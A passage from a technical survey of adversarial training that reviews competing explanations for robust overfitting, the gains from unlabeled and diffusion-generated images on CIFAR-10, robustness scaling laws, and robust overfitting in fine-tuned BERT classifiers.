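- Dividing the learning rate by larger factors, up to 20, made the decline steadily worse.
- As $\epsilon$ increased from 0 to 20/255, the decline grew until about 10/255 and then shrank.

A drop in the learning rate can't be essential to robust overfitting, because robust error on SVHN, where the learning rate starts low, rose before any drop. Robust overfitting seems to depend on steps small enough for the optimizer to fit what the attack adds.

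Wang and colleagues tried to restore the balance by strengthening the attack after the learning-rate drop. Training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 reduced the decline and brought the averaged network above 57% against 20-step PGD at 8/255, but training at 16/255 hurt robustness. Another of their methods, ReBAT, instead weakens the optimizer by using a smaller learning-rate drop and pulling the network's predictions towards those of its averaged version. With CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, ReBAT improved from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500.

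*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also attributes robust overfitting to the attack, but to its objective rather than its strength. PGD raises the training loss, which is only a proxy for classification error. BETA-AT searches for the change to the input that most favours a wrong class over the right one. Robust overfitting disappears under BETA-AT, which is evidence that the attack matters, though Wang and colleagues would also prescribe a more effective attack.

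### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that a network learns features shared between classes early in training and later stops using them, because one-hot labels penalize any support for a second class. For example, a wheel helps the network rule out "frog", but it also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car.

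To measure this, the paper computes how much each feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked images, averages the contributions over each class, and calculates how similar the averages are between classes. The class attribution similarity is the sum of the positive similarities. In the CIFAR-10 runs below, it fell along with robust accuracy.

| Training $\epsilon$ | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
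|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At 2/255, the similarity hardly changed between the two checkpoints. The paper attributes the smaller decline at very large $\epsilon$ to the network having learned fewer shared features in the first place. However, the robust accuracies in the table fall by similar fractions of their peak values (11%, 12% and 10%), so the decline is smaller mostly because the peak is lower.

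The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an $\ell_2$ attack and in a vision transformer. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network on another network's soft predictions, largely preserves the shared features and robust accuracy. In catastrophic overfitting, the similarity drops to 2.1, a hint that robust and catastrophic overfitting have something in common. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single framework, DOM, for these two failures and ordinary overfitting.

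A theorem in the cross-class paper shows how training can discard a useful feature. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss is the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the right class, plus a penalty on large weights. Working through the loss shows that training gives shared features a positive weight only if

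$$\epsilon < \tfrac12\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big),$$

whereas a class's own feature keeps a positive weight up to $\epsilon = \mu/2$. With $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the thresholds are about 0.22 and 0.5. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, training therefore drops the shared features. Yet giving them the same weight as the others would cut the chance of losing to a particular wrong class from about 31% to 24%.

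This explains a mismatch between loss and accuracy, but not overfitting. The theorem is about minimizing the average loss over the whole distribution, so it involves no difference between training and new pictures. The experiments are more relevant, but they show only that shared features and robustness decline together. Training with a penalty that keeps the similarity at its peak, without softening the labels, would test whether losing the features helps cause the decline in robustness.

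### Stability bounds that grow with training time

Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If replacing any one example changes the network little, training and test loss must be close. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, argue that attacks make training less stable because the robust loss isn't smooth. Two networks with nearly equal weights can have different worst-case perturbations, so their gradients can differ sharply.

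Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, capture this with a weaker form of smoothness, which *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, also uses. In the notation here, the gradient of the robust loss $h$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the jump that remains even when the weights are almost equal. A theorem by Dong and colleagues puts the jump at no more than $2\epsilon K$, where $K$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the picture changes.

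The consequence is easiest to see for a convex loss. Run training twice, on datasets that differ in one of $n$ examples, with learning rate $a$ and gradients of length at most $L$. A step on a shared example can push the two sets of weights apart by at most $a\rho$. A step on the example that differs, which comes up with probability $1/n$, can push them apart by at most $2aL$ more. After $T$ steps, the expected generalization gap is therefore at most

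$$aT\Big(L\rho + \frac{2L^2}{n}\Big).$$

The bound's first term grows with training time and doesn't shrink with more data. With $L = 1$, $\rho = 0.001$, $aT = 100$ and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.104, compared with 0.004 without an attack. Ten times as much data lowers the bound with an attack only to 0.1004.

The bound is consistent with the finding that longer adversarial training is riskier than longer ordinary training, but it grows at the wrong time. It increases with the sum of the learning rates, so on the usual 200-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10, about 95% of its growth comes before the first learning-rate drop, when the actual generalization gap is still small. Neural network losses aren't convex, and bounds for non-convex losses behave differently, but a bound that only increases during training can't explain why robust test accuracy first jumps and then falls.

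### Learning rate, curvature and gradient noise

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, address this timing. Each training step uses a random batch of images, so the weights fluctuate around a path. They bound the robust loss averaged over the resulting distribution of weights. One term in the bound is half the sum of $\lambda\sigma^2$ over all directions in weight space, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in a direction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights in that direction.

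Once the jitter has settled, each product is

$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{a}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2 - a\lambda/(1+\kappa)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\kappa$ is the momentum, the share of each update that carries over to the next. The formula requires $\lambda$ to stay below $2(1+\kappa)/a$. With $\kappa = 0.9$, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01, so a drop in the learning rate lets training enter much sharper regions.

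Xu and Zhang found that the largest curvatures on CIFAR-10 grew about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, while the gradient noise doubled. In an invented example, $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$ before the first learning-rate drop give a product of 0.68. The product is 0.051 right after the drop and 0.112 once $\lambda$ has reached 40 and $\gamma$ has reached 2. It falls sharply and then rises slowly without returning to its old level, much as robust test error does in the logs from 2020.

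In this example, nearly all of the later rise comes from gradient noise. Curvature would contribute more if it were close to its limit. The formula also implies another sharp fall when the learning rate drops again at epoch 150, but Xu and Zhang report that robust test accuracy declines further in that last stage. So the term can't fully explain the results, although it correctly predicts the first drop.

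Their account also helps explain why adversarial and ordinary training differ. For small attacks, the robust loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how quickly that loss changes with the input, and they argue that making this penalty small requires high curvature in some directions. In their ordinary training run, curvature and noise fell almost to zero at the lowest learning rate, while under adversarial training curvature kept rising. Weight perturbation limited both but left the training loss high. They suggest penalizing only some directions.

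### When fitting noise does no harm

Memorizing noise doesn't always make a model less robust, although several of these explanations rely on the assumption that it does. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still does well on new data. Jinghui Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that it can also occur under adversarial training. Their result covers linear classifiers on two noisy clusters with some wrong labels, and holds only for moderate attacks.

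An invented example shows why the strength of the attack matters. A linear classifier has 100 training pictures, a few of them mislabelled. Each picture has a signal worth 1 point towards its true class, which the attack can barely affect, and 10,000 pixels of random noise with standard deviation 1. To fit the wrong labels, the classifier adds weights on the noise that give every training picture $c$ extra points towards its assigned label. Spread over all the pixels, these weights shift the score of a new, unmodified picture by only about $0.1c$ points in a random direction. An attacker who can move every pixel by $\epsilon$ can use the same weights to take away about $8c\epsilon$ points.

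| | $\epsilon = 0.02$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points $c$ | 1.5 | 6 |
| Points the attack removes | 0.24 | 4.8 |
| Attacked score, mislabelled training picture | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| Average attacked score, new picture | 0.76 | −3.8 |
| Error on new, unmodified pictures | almost 0% | about 5% |

Both classifiers robustly fit every training picture, including those with wrong labels. The memorized noise does almost no harm under the weak attack, but under the strong one the classifier fails on nearly every new picture, even though it still gets about 95% right without an attack. Concentrating the weights on fewer pixels would reduce the attack's effect, so the outcome also depends on how the classifier memorizes.

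The case with the stronger attack resembles CIFAR-10, where standard accuracy holds up late in training while robust accuracy falls. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* similarly argues that, on its forgotten test images, the network keeps the robust feature but an attacker can override it by exploiting memorized noise. A benign result for linear classifiers therefore doesn't contradict robust overfitting, but it does mean that memorization is an incomplete explanation without a reason why an attacker can exploit what the network has memorized.

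### Experiments that separate the explanations

The success of a remedy is weak evidence for the idea behind it. Wang and colleagues tested remedies from rival explanations on the same CIFAR-10 network, with these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | What it targets | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Temporal ensembling | overconfident labels | 50.1% | 49.1% |
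| Adversarial weight perturbation | sharp minima | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | small-loss pictures | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| ReBAT | imbalance with the attack | 51.1% | 51.2% |

All four remedies prevent most of the decline, and their final accuracies are within about 2 points of each other. The remedies also overlap, since ReBAT uses soft targets and produces a flatter loss landscape, and this version of MLCAT perturbs the weights.

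Most of the explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. A small learning rate lets training enter sharper regions of the loss landscape, where the network can fit adversarial images that it couldn't fit before, and one-hot labels push it to do so. The network may then lose shared features, learn false associations between patterns and classes, or do both.

Strengthening the attack to 12/255 after the learning rate drops reduced robust overfitting, as expected if the overfitting comes from an attack that is too weak for the optimizer. If robust overfitting simply grew with the amount of label noise, this change should have made it worse, because a larger perturbation makes one-hot labels less suitable. The label-noise explanation is consistent with the result only if robust overfitting also requires a network that can fit the noisy labels.

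Separating the effects of sharpness and memorization would require networks with the same robust training loss but different curvature. One could train some networks with weight perturbation and some without, continue the perturbed runs until their robust training loss matches that of the others, and compare robust test accuracy. If the flatter networks did better, curvature would matter independently of training loss. If they did equally well, weight perturbation would work by making networks fit the training images less closely. Repeating the comparison with soft labels would show whether the labels matter when training loss and curvature are both equal.

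## Since 2019: closing the gap with unlabeled and generated images

The remedies in the last section mostly leave the training set unchanged. The 2018 theorem suggests that more training images would help, but labeling them is expensive. In 2019, several teams asked whether the additional images had to be labeled to improve robustness.

### Why a few labels can be enough

A network can fail on an attacked image because it misclassifies the original, or because the attack changes a correct answer. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, point out that changed answers cause most of the errors. Training can discourage these changes without labels, because it only has to keep the network's output stable across the perturbation set.

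Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this works in the Gaussian model, where a few labeled examples give good standard accuracy but not robust accuracy. Their method is called self-training:

1. Multiply each labeled example by its label, and average the results to get a first set of weights.
2. Use these weights to predict a label, called a pseudo-label, for every unlabeled example.
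3. Average the unlabeled examples, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, to get the final weights.

With $m$ unlabeled examples, the final weights are

$$\hat\theta = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i g_i ,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the pseudo-label, $y_i$ the true label and $g_i$ the noise in the example. If a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is correct, the bracket equals $2p-1$. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore shorten the signal without turning it in another direction, and the length of the weights doesn't affect the predictions. The noise term shrinks as $m$ grows. (The pseudo-labels also depend slightly on the noise, but this matters little in high dimensions.) If two thirds of the pseudo-labels are correct, the signal is a third as strong, so the learner needs about nine times as many examples as with true labels. If 90% are correct,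 it needs about 1.6 times as many.

The theorem sets the noise so that $n_0$ labeled examples give a standard error of at most one third. When $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough, those $n_0$ labels and

$$288\, n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabeled examples give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. With true labels throughout, the same formula holds with 4 in place of 288. The difference is a factor of 72, however many dimensions the inputs have. This is compatible with the lower bound of 2018, which counts examples whether or not they have labels.

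Uesato and colleagues similarly proved that, at the noise level of the original paper, one labeled example and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabeled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, also concluded that robust learning in this model can be almost as easy as standard learning. According to Carmon and colleagues, the procedure of Zhai, Cai and colleagues uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the Gaussian model this is the line through the two class centres, so labels are needed only to tell which end belongs to the positive class.

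Real collections of unlabeled images contain many irrelevant ones. Carmon and colleagues modelled this by assuming that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabeled examples carries any signal. The learner then needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples. If half the collection is irrelevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabeled examples in total.

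### Half a million extra photographs

For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues train an ordinary network on the labeled images, use it to label the unlabeled ones, and then run adversarial training with the TRADES loss on both sets together. The first network doesn't need to be robust, since it only labels unmodified images.

They took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web-search results of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset. Because most of the collection falls outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They then kept the 50,000 best-scoring images for each of the ten classes and removed any that were close to a test image.

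With these 500,000 images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without them. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images didn't improve robustness without an attack during training. Weak attacks don't seem to explain the gain in robust accuracy, because the images also helped a different training method, whose accuracy is proven to hold against every allowed change. Its guaranteed accuracy at $\epsilon = 2/255$ rose from 58.6% to 63.8%.

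SVHN allows a cleaner test of whether labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images have true labels that researchers can withhold. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the core training set alone, 86.0% with the extra images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and their true labels, so nearly all of the gain came from the images.

Uesato and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10 when they hid most of its labels. With 4,000 labeled images, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabeled images raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their labels raised it only slightly more, to 55.5%. When they made half of the pseudo-labels wrong at random, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points. This result is slightly at odds with the idea that label noise causes robust overfitting, although the experiment measured final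 accuracy, not the decline during training.

Their results with new photographs were more mixed. They also used 80 Million Tiny Images, but filtered it differently and tested with a stronger attack than the 20-step one. All the networks below have the same width.

| Extra images | Depth of network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
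| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 56.3% |

TRADES scored 52.6% under this attack without extra images, and the team's best result at the same depth was less than a point higher. Most of the reported improvement came with the deeper network. The team attributes the drop at 500,000 images to pictures that don't belong to any of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues gained from the same number of images, perhaps because their filter had a class for irrelevant pictures, but the two teams also used different losses. Zhai and colleagues added no new images to CIFAR-10, so the 2019 evidence for a large gain from 500,000 photographs comes mainly from Carmon and colleagues.

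### From augmentation to generated pictures

Few subjects have a collection like 80 Million Tiny Images, and its owners have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. Data augmentation, which alters the existing pictures, needs no outside source. Two augmentation methods, Cutout and mixup, had failed to beat early stopping in 2020. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one that developed ReBAT), Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation more effective by combining it with weight averaging in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). The combination helps less when the training set already includes many outside images.

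Rebuffi and colleagues also trained on a million pictures from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. This prevented robust overfitting after the learning rate dropped. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) studied the approach in detail in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. They trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, used the classifier to label the generated pictures, and ran adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated ones.

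Training with a million generated images raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet of depth 28 against a combination of strong attacks from 54.4% to 60.7%, and that of one of depth 70 from 57.1% to 63.6%. With 100 million generated images and longer training, the deeper network reached 66.1%, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier network trained with extra real photographs. By 2021, therefore, images derived entirely from the training set could replace outside ones.

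### How a generator trained on the same pictures can help

The improvement from generated images is surprising because the generator was trained on only the 50,000 training images. Its output can't contain any information about photographs that wasn't already in those images or in the generator's design. In the Gaussian model, generated data couldn't help get past the lower bound, because the bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that fits a generator and then samples from it. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore mean that ordinary adversarial training left some of the information in its 50,000 images unused.

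Gowal and colleagues give three conditions under which a network of unlimited size, trained on unlimited generated images, would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution. The ordinary classifier must label every realistic image correctly, the generator must never produce images that are adversarial to that classifier, and it must have some chance of producing images near every realistic one. The proportions of different kinds of images don't matter, nor does the number of unrealistic ones, because a network of unlimited size never has to lose accuracy on some images to gain it on others. A network of limited size does, so its generated training images should also appear in the right proportions.

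The conditions are idealized, and real systems can violate them badly. When Gowal and colleagues labeled the generated images with a classifier that was only 74.5% accurate, the depth-28 network still reached 58.2% robust accuracy.

They also tried a crude generator, a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of each class, which produces coloured blurs. Mixing these blurs with real images, at one part to four, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. It is surprising that the blurs helped at all, but the gain is modest, since single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points and this was the best of several proportions.

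Useful images should be both new and realistic. To measure this, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 samples from each source and used features from another network to find each sample's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other samples from the same source. For a perfect generator, the nearest neighbour would come from each of these three groups about a third of the time.

| Source of extra pictures | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another sample | Robust accuracy |
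|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | |
| Normal distribution | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 60.7% |

Mixup produces near-copies of the training images, which may be why it did so little in 2020. Samples from the diffusion model DDPM are as close to test images as to training images, so it isn't just copying its training images. BigGAN, an older type of generator, produces images that are too similar to each other. A network trained only on BigGAN images was 51.6 points more robust on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10 test images. With a million DDPM images, the difference was 5.7 points. Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that adversarial examples commonly lie where training examples are sparse, and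 a varied generator puts more examples in those places.

### How much generated data removes the late decline

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and varied the number of generated images while keeping the training time fixed. Each of the 400 epochs used 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. Every run therefore drew about 14 million generated images, and repeated each one more often when the collection was smaller. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet of depth 28 on CIFAR-10.

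| Generated pictures | Average uses of each | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 3 | 395 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | at most 1 | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

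The late decline shrinks from 9.1 points to 0.8 with 200,000 generated images and disappears with 500,000. All of these runs, including the one without generated images, used TRADES, label smoothing and weight averaging, so those three methods were not enough to prevent the decline on their own.

Without generated images, robust accuracy at the end of training was nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training set than on the test set. This gap closed as the number of generated images grew, because robust accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set.

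Longer training also became useful again. With 20 million generated pictures and a larger batch size, final robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated pictures, doubling the run to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. With a million generated pictures, augmentation beyond plain cropping and flipping no longer helped, and cutout, CutMix and three more elaborate schemes all scored slightly lower.

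The quality of the generated images also affects robustness. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Stopping EDM after 5 denoising steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.8%, while 20 steps gave an FID of 1.8 and a robust accuracy of 63.4%. FID doesn't fully predict robustness, since StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM in the earlier comparison but produced a less robust network.

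Wang and colleagues used 50 million images and a network of depth 70 to reach 70.7% robust and 93.3% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they reached 42.7% robust accuracy, compared with a previous best of 36.9% that relied on outside images.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

Would more of everything solve the problem? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict this. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, using almost every picture only once, and fitted a formula to the loss. For perfect generated data it is

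$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of pictures. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the second the loss due to limited data, and $E$ is what would remain if both were infinite. Worse pictures raise both $B$ and $E$, so a poor generator imposes a limit that no quantity of its pictures can overcome.

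When the images are good, $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation is best used to train a network about three times as large on about three times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too little data. Their network, with 267 million weights, reached 70.7% robust accuracy, while one with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 500 million images and reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, with 93.7% standard accuracy.

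Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect data and unlimited computation. In one version of the fit, $E$ is 0.48 and the predicted loss at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations is 0.53, so almost all of the loss remaining at that scale would be irreducible.

To examine the remaining errors, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. By their criteria, 727 no longer showed the labeled class. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly looked like something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. If people classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%.

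That is close to the predicted ceiling, though perhaps partly by luck. The human estimate rests on three people who knew the project, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at them. The ceiling is also an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their largest run. The invalid pictures are more solid evidence, because anyone can look at them. They show that a limit of 8/255 sometimes lets the attacker change what a picture depicts, making the original label wrong. Without those pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

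### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, is the usual source for records. *VanillaBench*, a comparison from July 2026, uses 98 RobustBench CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 attack, all from 2018 to 2024, which suggests that progress on the benchmark has slowed. The 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 was a record at the time, but the current record may be higher. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the plateau near 90% as the expected limit.

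Generated images helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues reached 45.3% at 4/255 with a ResNet-152, which is not a current record. Five million generated images added 0.9 points to the ResNet-152 and only 0.2 to the smaller ResNet-50. ImageNet already has over a million training images, so we would expect a smaller benefit if the main problem on CIFAR-10 were a lack of data. But the generator may also have been worse at producing large images.

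### How much of the gap is a shortage of data

There is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes the late decline in robust accuracy. Adding more images eliminates the decline even when the network, loss and training time stay the same. The explanations based on labels, sharp minima or shared features could still be correct, because a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has little opportunity to memorize, whatever the mechanism. But the result does mean that those mechanisms lower robust accuracy mainly when images repeat.

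The generated images that eliminated the decline came from a model trained on the same 50,000 images. The shortage on CIFAR-10 was therefore at least partly a shortage of distinct training images rather than of information about photographs.

Network size also appears to become the main bottleneck, rather than data, after the first 500,000 generated images. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added 1.2 points for the network of depth 28, while switching to the network of depth 70 with 1 million images and the same schedule added 2.2.

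The most robust networks no longer fail mainly because of the robust generalization gap, which Schmidt and colleagues set out to explain. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on generated images still failed on 28% of attacked test images. Because its supply of training images was nearly endless, few of its errors can come from memorizing them, and that gap should be small. Its errors must come mostly from its limited size and training, flaws in the image generator, and attacks that change what an image shows. More images would reduce the errors caused by limited size and training only if the network and the computing budget also grew.

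## 2023 to 2026: learning curves and data needs in language models

Nearly all the learning curves in earlier sections come from image classifiers that started from random weights. Adversarial training of a language model usually starts from a network pretrained on billions of words and often lasts for only a few passes through the new data. These differences could prevent a late decline in robustness, or few researchers may train for long enough to see one. Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers because their fixed list of answers makes successful attacks easy to count.

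### Robust test loss rises early in BERT

In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) looked for robust overfitting in BERT-base, an early pretrained language model. Their main task was SST-2, a dataset of sentences labeled positive or negative, with about 67,000 for training and 872 for validation. They trained the model for up to 100 epochs with three adversarial training methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, all of which perturb embeddings instead of words.

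Robust training loss fell to nearly zero within a few epochs. Robust test loss, measured under a ten-step PGD attack, only rose with every method tested. The reported results were similar for DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer model, and for AG News, a dataset of news texts on four topics. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, robust test error falls for many epochs before it rises. BERT may show no such early improvement because a pretrained network needs little more than one pass through the data to learn the task.

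However, the loss can rise without the classifier making more mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 attacked test sentences right. Early in training, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on those 85 sentences and 0.3 on the other 15, so its average loss is 0.27. Much later, it puts nearly all the probability on one class for every sentence, and the correct class gets 0.999 on the 85 sentences and 0.001 on the other 15. The average loss is now 1.04, nearly four times as high, but accuracy is still 85%.

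Rice and colleagues found that image classifiers make more errors late in training. Zhu and Rao define robust overfitting by the loss and don't claim that robust test accuracy falls as training continues. In their shorter FreeLB runs with moderate dropout, robust test loss varies between about 0.5 and 1.0, while robust test accuracy stays between 76% and 84%. Small changes in accuracy are hard to interpret because each result comes from a single run, and an accuracy of 80% on 872 sentences has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone.

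An earlier paper by Zhu and other co-authors, *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022), however, measures robust accuracy at each epoch for a variant of FreeLB with 30 attack steps and finds that this accuracy tends to improve slowly. So BERT becomes overconfident on attacked test sentences, but the evidence that it also becomes less accurate on them is weak.

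### A second attack on the training sentences

To find out what BERT had learned, Zhu and Rao attacked the training sentences again. PGD starts from a random point, so the second attack generally finds a different perturbation from the one used in training. With FreeLB and TAVAT, the loss stayed small and accuracy close to 100%, although Zhu and Rao had expected the new perturbations to reduce robustness. With InfoBERT, the loss gradually rose but remained below 0.8, and accuracy was somewhat lower.

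Zhu and Rao conclude that the model memorizes the adversarial training data, but a model that had memorized only particular perturbations should have failed the second attack. A better reading is that BERT becomes robust in a small region around each training sentence, and that this robustness carries over poorly to other sentences. On this reading, BERT memorizes the sentences and their labels.

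They also varied the length of the second attack from 0 to 30 steps. Loss rose sharply and accuracy fell once the attack took more than about ten steps, the number used in training. The number of steps largely determines the attack's strength in these experiments. If each step has length 0.01, ten steps cover at most about a tenth of the permitted distance, so a longer attack can reach perturbations that training never produced. Unlike robust overfitting, this failure occurs on the training sentences themselves, and it is less surprising because the training loss does not penalize errors under a longer attack.

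Resistance to embedding attacks also poorly predicts resistance to word changes. On SST-2, the FreeLB model has around 80% accuracy under the embedding attack but 8.9% under TextFooler, which replaces words. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, similarly found that perturbing the input text during training gives better robustness, while perturbing embeddings significantly improves generalization. Zhu and Rao acknowledge this gap but used PGD because each word-level attack combines several strategies, so results under one might not apply to another. Their curves therefore don't show whether robustness to word changes declines late in training.

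### Dropout, weight decay and flooding

Standard regularization might help if memorization is the problem. Zhu and Rao first tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the robust test loss, but the loss still rose from epoch to epoch, and robust accuracy fell. At rates of 0.7 to 0.9, the loss declined during training, but only because the network performed so poorly at the start, and robust accuracy remained low.

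Weight decay, the $\ell_2$ penalty that had also failed on CIFAR-10, did no better. Zhu and Rao varied its coefficient from 0.01 to 100. Small coefficients had little effect, values of 5 and 10 slightly reduced the loss in later epochs, and larger ones worsened both loss and accuracy.

The third method, flooding, stops the training loss from approaching zero. It replaces the loss $J_0$ with

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b,$$

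where $b$ is a chosen level. Above $b$, nothing changes. Below $b$, the gradient changes sign, so training pushes the loss back up. With $b = 0.1$, a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and the only way to reduce it is to become less confident. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% on the correct class.

With flooding at this level, the robust test loss stayed low and stopped rising, and robust accuracy under PGD improved. The loss was lowest at $b = 0.2$. As $b$ increased, training accuracy fell because the model no longer fitted every attacked training example.

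The flat loss curve is weak evidence that flooding improves robustness, because a method that limits confidence will reduce the loss on wrong answers even if the answers don't change. The gain in accuracy under PGD is stronger evidence, but it doesn't reliably extend to attacks that change words. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Training method | BERT on SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa on AG News | With flooding |
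|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.0 | 4.1 to 7.5 | 12.6 | |
| FreeLB | 8.9 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.6 | 11.2 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.3 | 6.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

With flooding, FreeLB gained 26 sentences on SST-2 and InfoBERT gained 4, but TAVAT lost 29. Flooding didn't help without adversarial training, contrary to other researchers' earlier claim.

### Larger models need fewer attacked examples

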